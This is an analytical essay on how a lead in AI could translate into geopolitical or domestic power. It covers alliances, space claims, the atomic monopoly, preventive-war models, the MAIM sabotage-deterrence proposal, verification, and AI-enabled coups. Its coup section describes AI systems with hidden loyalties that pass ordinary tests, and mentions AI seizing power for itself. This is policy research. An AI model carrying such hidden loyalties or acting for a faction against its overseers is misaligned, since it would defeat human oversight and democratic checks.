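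### Winning over other governments

A leader could also gain power by changing what other governments want. It might pay politicians, blackmail them with stolen messages, flood an election with persuasive propaganda, or supply the AI systems that ministers rely on for advice. A friendly government could then vote with the leader in international bodies, host its military bases, or promise not to sell chipmaking machines to the follower.

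The United States did some of this in Italy in 1948. The CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats, and the secretary of state, George Marshall, warned that American aid would end if the Communists won. They lost heavily, and the Soviet Union did not go to war over it. The follower can defend against such methods by publishing evidence of bribery, offering money of its own or helping the target government check an AI adviser for hidden loyalties. The leader's offer is credible only if politicians expect the help to continue after accepting it has made them unpopular.

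Nuclear weapons have not prevented allies from changing sides. In 1972 Egypt expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers, and by the end of the decade it was aligning with the United States, which has given it more than $1 billion a year in military aid for decades. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons but no credible way to use them to keep Egypt as an ally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed using AI to win allies in a similar way, with a coalition of democracies sharing the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, describes the proposal in an essay on decisive advantage.

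Winning over the follower's partners may be the leader's most promising route, because each country joins willingly and the follower loses nothing that it owns. If AI produced cures for major diseases, few governments would refuse them out of loyalty to a poorer patron. But they might worry that the leader would cut them off later. The follower could exploit that worry by giving away open-weight models, which it couldn't take back. It could also use force against a neighbour, as Russia did when it seized Crimea in 2014 after Ukraine's pro-Russian president had fled.

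Force is a poor way for the leader to win obedience. Mateusz observes that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. However, a leader with tireless AI police and translators might be able to occupy a country with far fewer soldiers. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders want almost nothing from it.

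### Orbits and minerals

Some valuable things have no owner yet, so a leader can take them without attacking anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has allowed companies to keep what they extract there. Radio frequencies and the best orbits go largely to operators who register first and launch on time. Most working satellites around Earth already belong to SpaceX's Starlink network. A leader with cheap rockets and automated factories could fill the most useful orbits with communication and surveillance satellites.

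A leader can make such a claim credible without a threat. Once the satellites are in place, the follower has to either accept them or attack first. But an attack on satellites kills nobody, so the follower's threat to carry one out is more believable than a threat of a nuclear strike. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, the collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. A leader with 50,000 satellites would have far more to fear from such debris than a follower with 500. The follower could use this vulnerability to bargain for a share of the orbits.

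Most minerals on Earth belong to some country, except those on the deep seabed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters, bypassing the UN body that most countries recognise. Seabed nickel and cobalt would be useful, but they wouldn't make one country dominant, and followers could mine there too. Minerals from space are much further off. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years and about $1 billion to bring back 121.6 grams of an asteroid.

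That would change if robots could build mines and factories in space, which is how Davidson thinks a temporary economic lead might become permanent. The follower would hardly risk a war to stop the first few claims, even if they later proved to be its greatest loss. An asteroid belt that nobody can yet use is worth almost nothing to it today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend early work on a legal framework for property in space. Countries will find it easier to agree on shares while none of them knows who will get there first.

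### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949. The table takes its figures for the US arsenal from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The historian David Alan Rosenberg's mid-year counts are lower: nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948.

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
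| 1946 | 11 | The Soviet Union opposes the Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 32 | Communists tighten their control of Poland and Hungary |
| 1948 | 110 | Communists take over Czechoslovakia; the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 235 | The blockade ends; the Soviet Union tests a bomb; Communists win the Chinese civil war |

The United States first tried to use its atomic monopoly to get an agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working, so the Soviet Union would in effect have had to stay without the bomb in return for an American promise to disarm later. The Soviet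 Union wanted everyone to destroy their bombs first, and the talks soon stalled.

Some people wanted to add a threat of force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic facilities of any country outside its alliances that tried to build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should be ready to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. President Truman never made such a threat and publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

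The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, had described to the Soviets in detail. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Its shortage of uranium was a greater obstacle than the design, just as a shortage of chips would be for a country that stole an AI model. A leader can also badly misjudge how long its advantage will last. Shortly before the Soviet test on August 29, 1949, American intelligence still thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

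The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking small steps of its own. When the Soviets cut the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost 11 months, and the Western allies defeated it by flying in food and coal. Soviet pilots could have stopped the airlift only by shooting down unarmed planes, which left Stalin to decide whether Berlin was worth a war.

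### Why the monopoly gained so little, and whether AI would gain more

The early American nuclear arsenal was too small to win a war. In May 1949 a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon examined a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but did not expect it alone to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. That army served as a deterrent before the Soviet Union had a bomb. By the time the United States had enough bombs to do much more damage, it no longer had a monopoly. CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009* lists 369 American and five Soviet bombs in 1950, and 3,057 American and 200 Soviet bombs in 1955.

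American leaders' willingness to strike also mattered. Winter-Levy thinks that they doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and that they did not want another war or a reputation as the aggressor. A threat to kill hundreds of thousands of people over Polish elections would have been hard to believe and even harder to carry out.

Later nuclear powers have had similar trouble. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to get another country to give something up or change its behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that a threat works best when a country can seize what it is demanding, or can punish a refusal without much harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. Their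 data can't include countries that gave way before anyone threatened them. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that the side with more nuclear weapons tended to win crises between nuclear powers, but his finding is based on only 20 crises.

AI differs from nuclear weapons on the two points that Sechser and Fuhrmann emphasise. A leader could use AI to seize a design or an orbit directly, and could punish a refusal with little harm to itself by withholding a service or disrupting a port for a day. These uses would also provoke less of the public revulsion that restrained Truman, whose government refused to threaten Moscow with atomic bombs but was willing to pay for an Italian election campaign. AI would also be less scarce than the first bombs, since a leader can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

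The other reasons for restraint would still apply to AI, some of them more strongly. A nuclear-armed follower can do far more damage to the leader than the Soviet army could do to the United States in 1948. The leader's monopoly may also be shorter, if followers remain months behind rather than four years. And the American experience suggests that wealth may work better than weapons. From 1948 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion in aid and tied it closely to the United States. Czechoslovakia had wanted to take part but withdrew on Stalin's orders.

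## Whether states could deter each other from building superintelligence

A follower that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, its partners or its share of the world economy could try to stop the leader while the two are still fairly evenly matched. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. The United States considered such an attack during its nuclear monopoly, when it was the leader. With AI, the follower may have the stronger motive, because it might expect never to catch up.

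### Why a declining state might attack

War is wasteful, so two states that agree on who would probably win could both do better by dividing the prize without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains that they may fight anyway because a state that is growing stronger can't commit to keeping the bargain later, when no court or police force can force it to.

Suppose that a leader and a follower are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, and that the winner of a war would keep all of it from then on. The follower's chance of winning is p1 this year and p2 in every later year. War costs it c a year, and each year counts for δ times as much as the year before. Fighting now is then worth (p1 − c)/(1 − δ). If the follower waits, the most the leader can do is to let it have the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year the leader will offer only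 enough to make war not worth starting, which is p2 − c a year. The follower therefore does better by attacking if

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

Fearon treats the cost of war as a single sum, but the condition is otherwise the same. With δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p1 = 0.5, the right side is 0.12 and war now is worth 3 to the follower. If the follower's chance of winning will fall to 0.45, waiting is worth up to 3.25, so it waits. If its chance will fall to 0.1, the leader can soon take the whole prize without provoking a war, so waiting is worth only 1 and the follower attacks. With these values, the follower attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.42.

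*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a similar model, but the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. The table compares the two models, assuming that a war destroys a fifth of the prize in Powell's version.

| Follower's later chance of winning | Value of waiting in Fearon's version (war is worth 3) | Value of waiting in Powell's version (war is worth 4) |
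|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.25 | 6.04 |
| 0.30 | 1.90 | 4.96 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.52 |

In both versions, the follower accepts the small decline and fights over the large one. At 0.30, it fights only in Fearon's version, where the leader will keep all the gains from peace. A follower that could count on a good share of those gains would accept a much larger decline.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. With the numbers above, the follower would never do better by attacking if its chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal yearly steps. But the leader would have to make large concessions during the shift, starting with three-quarters of the prize in the first year. If an intelligence explosion compressed the whole decline into one year, the follower could not trust any bargain.

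Fearon points out that in this model the follower fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than an attack by the leader. An American promise never to invade China would therefore not remove China's motive. Giving China some of the sources of power now might, because China could rely on this more than on a promise to share them later. This is one argument for the proposed joint AI projects.

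An all-out war between nuclear powers would be far too destructive for this logic to justify. In the same example, if the follower would lose 0.4 a year or more from war, it would accept any decline rather than fight. It would lose much less by sabotaging the leader, provided this didn't lead to war, so sabotage is the more likely form of preventive attack.

Fearon doubts that AI will produce the steep decline his model requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not give anyone a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, so fear of a rival winning the race is a poor reason for extreme measures. But Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the same volume that even an unfounded fear could cause a preventive attack.

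Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to attack. China might be content to let American companies go first, then steal or copy their findings and put them to use faster than the United States does. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a superintelligence built by a private company.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

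In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each major power threatens to disable any rival project that seems likely to give its owner sole control of superintelligence. They mainly want to deter AI research that runs without people, which they call "intelligence recursion" and expect to set off an intelligence explosion.

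The follower has two reasons to carry out the threat. If the leader's project succeeds, the leader may dominate the follower. If the leader loses control of its superintelligence, the follower is in danger along with everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the threat is practical because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a determined state could delay chip supplies for months or years.

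A state would first spy on a rival, then secretly interfere with its training runs, and would physically attack its data centres only if these milder steps failed. Each step shows the rival that its opponent is serious and gives the two sides another chance to negotiate.

The proposal includes several measures to prevent escalation. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that a rival took it for a bid for dominance.

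MAIM therefore requires each country to leave its own AI projects somewhat exposed. Oscar Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what is going on. But foreign spies who can watch a project can probably also steal from it. A leading country that accepted MAIM would give up its chance of dominance and also risk losing its lead.

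Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the prediction that states will deter each other from building superintelligence and the recommendation that they should as separate claims. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The prediction requires all three, so its probability is about 25%.

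The same figures imply a 17% chance that China's sabotage works and the United States refuses to back down. Refusal would not necessarily mean war, since American companies might rebuild in better-protected sites. Still, if Delaney is right, serious Chinese sabotage would have a 40% chance of ending in some kind of confrontation. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who recommends MAIM needs to estimate both probabilities.

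### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two differ in nearly every respect that made nuclear deterrence stable.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals can see | Silos, tests and missile launches | Data centres, but not new algorithms or what the chips are doing |
| The line that nobody may cross | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which arrives by degrees |
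| What carrying out the threat achieves | Lasting destruction of cities and industry | Usually a delay |
| Whether the threat survives the leader's success | Yes, if the second strike is secure | Probably not |
| Who is involved | Mainly two governments during the Cold War | Several governments and at least a dozen companies |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on threatening to stop a project before it is finished. A state therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and its threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They also say that MAIM needs to last only some years, until governments have a more stable way to verify each other's behaviour.

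This reply is fair, but it also shows why a threat of sabotage is harder to manage than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A country with missile submarines can wait for proof that it is under attack and still retaliate. Sabotage has to happen before the leader succeeds, because a superintelligence could probably protect its owner's data centres. A country that is unsure how close the leader is could therefore lose its only chance to act if it waits for better evidence.

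Delaying a project is also less useful than destroying it. A six-month setback would wipe out a four-month lead, but the leader would start again and the follower would have to repeat the sabotage against a better-defended target. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That comparison is not encouraging because Iran recovered from the Stuxnet attack. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten retaliation, unlike the United States or China.

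Delaney notes that the leader could avoid crossing a clear line by using salami tactics, adding chips and enlarging training runs a little at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, both sides would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, while the automation of research is much less obvious. AI agents take over the work a few tasks at a time, and no particular share of it marks the point at which a rival should intervene.

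Deterrence is also harder when more than two countries are involved. Russia has little AI of its own, so it has less to lose than China from mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a country might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. An understanding between the United States and China would not bind Russia, and after an anonymous attack the United States might blame the wrong country.

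### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues mainly that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are easy to count, and miss progress in algorithms, model design and training data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations, even though the company was hardly hidden. As training becomes more efficient, the visible signs will become even less reliable.

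The speed of AI progress and the number of laboratories make it harder for states to monitor each other. A breakthrough could happen between one intelligence report and the next, and American spies would have to follow many Chinese laboratories while Chinese spies followed at least a dozen in the United States. An agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and a government that catches the agent can't tell which was the purpose. The rival may also plant false evidence that it is behind.

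The follower could then overlook a real bid for superintelligence, or it might sabotage something harmless, such as chips that China had stockpiled for a national cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of real bids but wrongly flags 5% of other projects. About 73% of its alarms would then be false.

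Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side thinks, "If they attack, we lose", and so decides to attack first. Fearon is more sceptical of this kind of reasoning. In July 1914, European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of striking first, but they still didn't think it made war inevitable. A first-strike advantage is more dangerous when states already have another reason to fight, such as the prospect of permanent decline.

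Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but attribute the problem to the race itself. They argue that frightened governments would spy on and misjudge each other even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the proposal at least gives them a reason to allow inspections. They add that it matters less that most alarms are false if escalation starts with a private warning.

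That is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but a weaker reason to expect MAIM to work. A warning gives the leader time to finish or hide, so a follower that believes it has only weeks left will want to skip the warning. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. They are probably right, given the limits on computing power and training time, but the follower would have to detect the project, decide and act within those months.

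Governments can't solve this by telling each other the truth. According to Fearon, Japan knew before its 1904 war with Russia that its army was much better than Russia thought. If Russia had believed this, it might have compromised. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan couldn't prove it without revealing how it planned to win. An AI company with a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position, because the best proof of what the model can do would also help rivals copy or counter it.

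### Whether a threat of sabotage would change the leader's mind

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, object that MAIM might not deter anyone even if the threat were believable. A leading state would lose its project whether it gave it up or carried on and was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

Suppose a superintelligence project would cost the leading state 10 units and be worth 100 if it succeeded. The state would gain on average by trying unless it expected sabotage to work more than 90% of the time, because failure would lose it only the 10 units. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker who fails ends up far worse off than one who never tried. If a failed project also brought sanctions that cost the state another 50 units, the threshold would fall to 60%.

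Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a leader that intends to continue. The leader would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and it might choose a less provocative way to develop AI than full automation. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, other states would at least know what it intended. In the example, protection that raised the project's cost from 10 to 40 would cut the 90% to 60%. But good protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so the net effect could go either way.

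Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening to sabotage another country's research is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as governments understand what is at stake, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government that sees its companies as developing medicines and office software will regard an attack on them as aggression and respond on that basis, even if the self-defence argument is sound.

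The RAND researchers also worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to Arnold, that this danger exists with or without MAIM. Mueller suggests making a preventive attack less attractive. A leader can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the follower with openness and shared technology. Threatening retaliation is the weakest of these against secret sabotage, because the leader may not know whom to punish.

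RAND researchers have since developed some of these ideas. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to disruption, drawing on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

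Making projects resilient is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which relies on them staying vulnerable. Resilience is the better policy if the follower's fears are exaggerated, because it makes a rash attack pointless. But if the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, resilience takes away the follower's mildest means of stopping the leader. The follower would then have to give in or consider something more violent.

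### The argument against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race generally assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman examine what would follow if both assumptions were true, without claiming that either is.

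An American project to build superintelligence would create a serious risk of war, because rivals would see it as a threat to their survival. The United States could avoid that risk only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win. If they didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. The United States probably couldn't hide so large a project. And if rivals thought they might win, the race would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Espionage would let rivals keep up, but preventing it might lead them to attack.

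If superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. To get that far ahead before others caught up, the system would have to improve extremely quickly, leaving its developers little time to check that their safety methods still worked. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient superintelligence could give a few people power over the country that built it.

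They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

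With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that cooperation could survive fairly unreliable inspections.

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind compared with how bad it is to race. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a state that holds back while its rival races could lose its independence. If the payoff for that outcome is −100 instead of 0, the state must be 93% confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 11%. But if a race were equally disastrous, so that its payoff also fell from 1 to −100, even a small chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. Someone who thinks war and loss of control are unlikely will therefore demand much better inspections than someone who thinks a race would probably kill everyone.

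A government could also value winning alone more than mutual restraint. If it were far ahead and confident of controlling its AI, it might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's best reply is that this confidence would be mistaken. That may be true, but it won't help if the government doesn't realize it.

They give their own example of a rational state that would race. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If an agreement with imperfect inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

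*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using a series of game models. When the models include dangers that grow over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse and loss of control, the conditions for cooperation could arise.

The argument doesn't apply to everyone who wants to stay ahead in AI. A country might compete for better medicines, a richer economy or a stronger conventional army without expecting to dominate anyone. An essay in Lawfare objects to the word "race" because competition in AI has no finish line. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological advantage is different from racing to superintelligence. But the same companies do both, so a government that wanted only the economic benefits could still end up with a superintelligence project.

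### What verification would need

A workable ban would cover something that inspectors can check early, such as very large training runs or AI systems that do research without human approval. A ban on "superintelligence" itself would be useless, because nobody could say that a country had broken it until it was too late.

States also need to know where the chips are. Satellite images can reveal large data centres and roughly indicate their computing power, as estimates for Huawei's Horinger site show. Devices that report a chip's location could reveal smuggled or hidden stocks. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can switch from serving customers to running AI researchers within a day. Proposals include monitoring built into the chips, AI-assisted inspections, outside auditors and whistleblower protection. Katzke and Futerman expect a combination of such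 methods to work better than any one alone.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms-control treaties are rare mainly because a state that lets inspectors see enough to prove it is complying may also expose its military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that treaties work best for technologies whose military uses look different from their civilian ones and that aren't spread throughout the economy. Nuclear weapons mostly meet both conditions, but AI meets neither. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

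Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an exception, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on the result. They warned that this could change if training needed less computation or could be spread over many sites, and both are now happening. The leading companies also use closely related models for research and for paying customers, so there may be no separate project to inspect. Keeping large training runs in different buildings from military AI would help, since inspectors could then enter the training buildings without seeing the military work.

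Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable rather than limiting AI as a whole. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on distinct hardware, watermarks or safety rules for military systems, and shut out anyone who refused. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. Such rules could make an AI-guided weapon easier to identify, but they would do little about a company automating its own research.

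The less time a secret project needs, the better inspections have to be to catch it. If inspectors had a 30% chance each month of exposing a project, they would catch one that needed a year about 99% of the time, but one that needed three months only 66% of the time. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the greatest danger lies in the years when nobody knows how far anyone has got. Miles Brundage disagrees, because companies and governments cut corners when they hurry. Slower progress would also give inspectors more months to find a violation, which supports Brundage's position.

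A government that discovered cheating would still have to respond. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting a race would usually be enough to keep states from cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would sign an agreement only if they could disable a project that broke it. They therefore see the threat of sabotage as a way to secure inspections as well as a substitute for them. Their argument makes sense while data centres are easy to find and damage, so any agreement would have to be in place before the leading projects became too well protected or too scattered for a rival to stop.

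## Who would hold power inside the leading country or company

Particular people within a country or company give orders to its AI systems, and a country could pull ahead of every rival without settling who those people would be. In a democracy, judges, legislators, generals and civil servants can obstruct a leader, and a company's board, investors and staff can constrain its chief executive. A small group can gain lasting control only if these people lose the power to refuse to cooperate.

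Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest in *AI-enabled coups* that the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country leads on superhuman AI, then extend their power from there. They consider this danger comparable in importance to that of an AI system seizing power for itself, which differs mainly in whom the system serves.

### Why rulers have needed other people

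On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out. The soldiers did not remove them. Of the 300 members, 190 voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement.

Yoon was attempting an *executive coup*, in which a head of government removes the legal limits on their own power. In a *military coup*, officers remove the government. In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson explains military coups using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers hate fighting one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it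 becomes true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough to carry out a coup, provided the rest don't know how many others object.

Suppose a soldier would lose 10 units by ending up on the losing side of a coup, and values doing their duty at 2 units. If the coup has a chance q of succeeding, the soldier's expected loss is 10(1 − q) from joining and 10q − 2 from resisting, so they resist only while q is below 0.6. A soldier who valued duty at 8 would resist while q is below 0.9. Beliefs about whether a coup will succeed can also reverse. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez and announced that he had resigned. Word spread that he hadn't, and loyal troops restored him within two days.

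Developers could train AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders, or to obey their commander, regardless of how likely a coup was to succeed. An automated army could therefore be a better safeguard against coups than any human army has been, or a greater danger, depending on who decides what it is trained to obey.

AI would also reduce the number of people needed to carry out a plot. If 50 people have to take part and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, it has an 8% chance of staying secret. With five people, the chance is 77%. Extra copies of one AI model add much less risk than extra people, because if one copy would keep the secret, the others probably would too.

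Rulers need civilians as well. Davidson cites Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. With capable enough AI, such a government could replace the people who wouldn't cooperate. Stead and Hobbs apply the same reasoning to a leader's inner circle. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and company heads have depended on boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's wishes without these people's help.

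The check could also disappear without anyone plotting to remove it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) similarly treats modern democracy as a historical exception that grew out of unusual conditions, which may not last.

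Norway is an encouraging counterexample. It was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, so democratic institutions can survive a government's access to easy money. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work as soldiers, nurses and tax inspectors, and a government with transformative AI might not.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier: loyalty to the heads of institutions, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

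AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. Davidson expects American soldiers, who swear an oath to the Constitution, to give a president very little help with a coup. Military robots, however, would have whatever loyalties their makers and owners chose, and Davidson says it might be completely legal under current law to program them to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions. A legislature could require robots to refuse illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis the two sides disagree about what is legal. Having robots stand aside until the dispute is over could also help a coup. Davidson points out that if 10% of them secretly favoured the plotters and the other 90% did nothing, the plotters would win.

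An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if it appears to serve its users or the law but would act for someone else when it mattered. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could build one in. Institutions would go on trusting the system, and ordinary tests might not reveal the loyalty, because the system would behave well nearly all the time. If several ministries used the same model, they would all have the same problem. The general defences are the ones banks use: no one can make a change alone, every change leaves a record, and outsiders inspect the records.

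Exclusive access can be dangerous even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. A few people with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan strategy, break into opponents' networks or design weapons. The risk is greater when AI progress is faster. If the best model was unreleased, outsiders might not know about the group's advantage.

### The route through a head of government

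Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but elected leaders have dismantled some of them from within. Davidson's clearest case is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Davidson also cites Hungary, where Viktor Orbán weakened the courts and the press over 16 years in office. Orbán still had to win elections, however, and has since been voted out, in April 2026.

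A leader with advanced AI might start, as Chávez did, by appointing loyalists to the courts and the main agencies. Because appointments are public, legislators and judges can resist this without secret information.

A country's leader could replace officials with AI systems that take instructions from the leader's own office. A legislature can refuse to pay for these systems, an AI company can refuse to supply them on those terms, and dismissed officials can go to court. The government would say it was replacing officials to save money, which might well be true. To recognise the danger, all three would have to know whether the systems follow the leader's office or the law when the two conflict, and who can change that setting.

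With fewer officials to object, the leader could use AI against opponents, for example to search every civil servant's messages for signs of disloyalty or to work out which legislators would give in to pressure. Executive coups usually involve years of manoeuvring between a leader and the people trying to stop them. Davidson expects a leader who has powerful AI and can keep similar systems from the other side to have a large advantage. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could still fight back, but they would need records of how the government was using its AI and would need to know that this AI was better than any they could buy.

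Automating the armed forces would take longer. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, so replacing a tenth of them would take about 130,000 robots. Unless robot factories had already multiplied, Congress would vote on several annual budgets before the military had that many, and could attach conditions each time. Legislators and generals would need to be able to test how the robots responded to illegal orders, including an order to clear the legislature.

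At some point the leader would openly break the law, perhaps by ignoring an election result. Everybody would then know what was happening, but the coup would be harder to stop. The remaining human soldiers would face the same choice as the soldier in the example above, but q would be higher because the machines would not change sides. A general strike would achieve little if AI ran the ports and power stations. The people best placed to prevent the coup would have had to act years earlier, when it still looked like a programme to modernise the government.

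### The route through a company

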